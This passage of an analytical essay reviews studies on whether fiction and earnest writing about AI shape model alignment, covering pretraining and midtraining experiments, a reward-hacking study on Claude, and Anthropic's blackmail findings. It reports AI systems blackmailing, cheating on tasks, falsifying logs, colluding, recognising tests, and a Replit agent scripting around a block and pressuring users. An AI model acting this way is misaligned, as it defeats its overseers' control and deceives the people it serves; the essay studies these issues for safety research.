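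Each full training run cost about $35,000, and the researchers trained only one model per condition. Their margins of error account for changes in the wording of the questions but not for variation between training runs. The questions are also simple, and a few are debatable. One scores a model as misaligned if it follows an instruction not to reveal a hidden prompt.

### Papers and thrillers in one mixture

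The synthetic documents were research papers, news articles, lecture transcripts, textbook chapters, passages from science fiction, and film summaries. Tice and colleagues mixed the six forms together and give no separate results for each, even in the appendices, so the study cannot show which forms had more effect.

A breakdown by form might not have settled the matter anyway, because the documents resembled one another. For every form, the researchers told the writing models to explain what the AI did, why, and why it rejected the alternative. One film summary in the misaligned set, "The Quiet Signal", follows its plot with a bulleted list of reasons for the AI's decision. A supposed research paper describes a hypothetical AI that approves faulty code to avoid an audit. Because the fiction includes essay-like explanations and the papers discuss invented events, they give a model less basis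 for treating the two forms differently than a real novel and a report of a real experiment would.

In one appendix, the researchers tested fiction by itself, replacing the scenario documents with one of two collections of stories about good AI systems. The first collection rewrote public-domain novels, such as *Huckleberry Finn*, to include a loyal AI companion. The second followed a virtuous being identified only by a special token. Both collections reduced misaligned answers much less than the scenario documents did.

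This is weak evidence that fiction has less influence than earnest writing. The scenario documents themselves included fiction, and they covered the same dilemmas as the test, while the stories mostly took place in other settings. The documents were also far more concentrated, averaging about 740 tokens, nearly all about an AI's decision. The rewritten novels averaged about 169,000 tokens, and the AI was often a minor character.

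When the prompt told the model trained on the second collection that it was the being from the stories, it did better than the model trained on ordinary text. That comparison is also flawed, because the model trained on the stories had also trained on filtered text, which by itself lowered the rate of misaligned answers in the main experiment.

Researchers could use the published documents to run a first test of genre with little compute. The final-stage models' answers changed a great deal after training on only 500 million tokens of synthetic text. If the six forms are of similar size, each has roughly 900 million tokens of aligned text and as many of misaligned text, so researchers could continue training copies of one model, each on a different form. To compare fiction fairly with earnest writing, though, they would need stories that read like fiction.

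### A stronger model and more realistic tests

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, used the same documents with a more capable pretrained model, about the size of OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini. The researchers finetuned one copy on 230,000 of the aligned documents and another on 230,000 of the misaligned ones, about 340 million tokens each. A third copy skipped this stage. All three then went through supervised finetuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and question answering. The researchers left out safety training because it could have strengthened or hidden the documents' effect.

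On the questions from *Alignment Pretraining*, the aligned copy scored best and the misaligned copy worst, as expected. The differences were smaller than in the original study, and smaller still on the textbook questions.

The pattern mostly disappeared in seven tests of the models' replies to chat messages. They covered, among other things, compliance with OpenAI's written rules for its models, deception in conversations drawn from real ChatGPT use, and willingness to blackmail someone. The aligned and misaligned copies scored about the same on five of the seven. The aligned copy did better on the blackmail test, and the misaligned copy on the test of concern for people's long-term well-being.

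In the agentic tests, the models carried out tasks instead of only answering questions. Some tests gave them a chance to break rules secretly or underperform on purpose, and others set coding problems they could pass only by cheating. The three copies' average scores did not differ significantly. The aligned copy did best on tests of whether a model would falsify logs or collude with another agent, but worst on one that involved checking long documents.

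Both finetuned copies scored at least as well as the third copy on every chat test, and much better on blackmail and long-term well-being. OpenAI hypothesizes that documents of either kind make alignment more salient to the model, so that it learns good behavior from fewer examples during reinforcement learning. This does not explain where those examples would come from, since the reinforcement learning rewarded mathematics, code and answers to questions. However, scores on most of the chat tests did rise during that stage.

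OpenAI also raises the possibility that the documents made the models better at recognizing tests. Many of the documents are about AI systems under evaluation, and a model that recognizes a test may behave well only during the test. The experiment did not control for this.

Two explanations of how writing about AI shapes behavior, the reliability argument and the idea that fiction supplies characters, both imply that a text showing deception makes deception more likely. If the salience hypothesis is right, this is a problem for both, because the subject of the text matters more than what the AI in it decides to do.

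The researchers suggest that 340 million tokens may have been too few to change the model much, and that text added earlier in training might have a more lasting effect. Adding more of one kind of text changed little, but the third copy had also gone through ordinary pretraining, with whatever web text about AI that included, so the experiment does not show how the model would have behaved without any such text.

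### Documents about reward hacking

The documents in these experiments describe AI systems in general, but a 2025 Anthropic study by Hu trained versions of Claude on invented Wikipedia articles, blog posts and similar documents about Claude itself. AI Futures Project calls the study the clearest example of self-fulfilling misalignment. One set of documents said that Claude constantly engaged in reward hacking, which means getting a high score on a task by exploiting flaws in the scoring. The other set said that Claude was well aligned and never did this. On a difficult task that offered a chance to cheat, the version trained on the first set cheated more often.

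All of these documents were written to look like sincere factual writing. The result suggests that such writing can change how a model behaves, as well as how it answers questions about AI. It doesn't show whether a story about a cheating AI would have had the same effect. The difference might also come partly from the second set of documents, since praise for Claude's honesty could have reduced cheating.

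AI Futures Project doubts that the effect matters much in practice. It argues that documents are far more salient to a model in finetuning than in the middle of a pretraining corpus. It also points out that cheating dropped sharply after every kind of post-training that addressed the model's behavior. Some of the effect remained after training that only taught the model how to format its answers, and a slight increase in cheating remained in one other condition. In a footnote, the group concedes that salience might also have made the effect easier to train away, in which case beliefs absorbed gradually in pretraining could be weaker at first but harder to remove.

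The group also expects reinforcement learning to produce misbehavior unrelated to stories. In its example, the software company Replit told an AI agent to solve a problem without editing a certain file. Editing that file was the most natural solution, so the agent edited it anyway. When Replit blocked its access, the agent wrote a separate script to get around the block and then tried to persuade users to make the change. An agent could learn this kind of persistence from rewards for finishing tasks, without any text about rebellious machines.

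Another objection is that any one essay or scenario adds very little to the thousands of existing stories about good and bad AI. This is a reasonable defense of a single author, but it is less relevant to earnest AI-risk writing as a whole, which is what the reliability argument is about.

Two findings in *Alignment Pretraining* serve as replies to AI Futures Project, though the paper does not respond to it by name. Removing ordinary web text about AI changed the models' answers, which suggests that text can influence a model without the extra salience that finetuning gives it. The effects of the added documents also persisted through post-training.

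Neither reply is decisive. Each dilemma appeared in nearly 2,800 misaligned documents on average, so the added documents were hardly background text. They also affected the models' answers most when they came last, as we would expect if the objection about salience is right. The post-training included no reinforcement learning, and its safety examples dealt mostly with harmful requests from users, with little on deception or power-seeking by the AI itself. OpenAI's experiment did include reinforcement learning, and the documents made little consistent difference except on questions close to their content. The evidence so far on how a deployed agent behaves therefore favors AI Futures Project.

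The two groups largely agree about what developers should do. AI Futures Project argues that if the effect is real, developers can leave out the harmful text or add text about well-behaved AI, so writers need not stop discussing the dangers. Tice and colleagues found that adding aligned documents worked better than removing text. Before post-training, the rate of misaligned answers was 9 percent with added documents alone and 4 percent with both methods, but this extra benefit largely disappeared after post-training.

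### Developers who blame portrayals of AI

In May 2026 Anthropic publicly blamed its training text for Claude Opus 4's use of blackmail in a simulated corporate scenario. According to Euronews (2026), the company wrote on X that the source was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". The model had resorted to blackmail in 96 percent of runs of that scenario, though Silicon Canals points out that this figure does not describe ordinary conversations.

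In its technical post, as quoted in Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"* (2026), the company instead traces the model's expectations to "science fiction stories". The difference between the two statements matters here because internet text about evil AI also includes research papers, forecasts and news reports. Euronews blurred this difference by introducing the statement on X, which does not mention fiction, as a claim about fictional stories.

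Silicon Canals reports that Anthropic's preferred explanation is that gaps in safety training let behavior from pretraining return when the model acts as an agent. Neither this explanation nor the remedies show which texts were responsible. Anthropic found that documents about Claude's constitution, the company's statement of the character and values it wants Claude to have, improved alignment on tests very unlike the training text, as did the stories about well-behaved AI. Fiction and earnest writing therefore both appear able to shape a model. To find the cause of the blackmail, researchers would need to compare a model pretrained without science fiction about AI with one pretrained without serious writing about AI risk.

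The blackmail tests give mixed evidence on whether the model was acting out a story. IFLScience reports that the model was slightly more likely to attempt blackmail under a made-up name such as "Alex", which the researchers took as a sign that it had slipped into a dramatic role. But *Agentic misalignment*, Anthropic's original study, found that Claude misbehaved more when it stated that the situation was real than when it stated that it was in a test. One might expect the reverse if the model treated the scenario as fiction, although a character in a story also believes its situation is real.

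OpenAI is worried about a different possible source. Its post begins with the hypothesis that AI safety discourse, including discussions of misalignment risk, could shape how agents expect AI to behave. The result of OpenAI's own blackmail test fits poorly with Anthropic's explanation. If portrayals of bad AI cause blackmail, the copy trained on 340 million tokens of them should have blackmailed more than the copy that skipped this stage, but it blackmailed less. That test used a different model and only a minimally adapted version of one scenario. The documents also mixed fiction with imitation research, so the result counts equally against both as sources.
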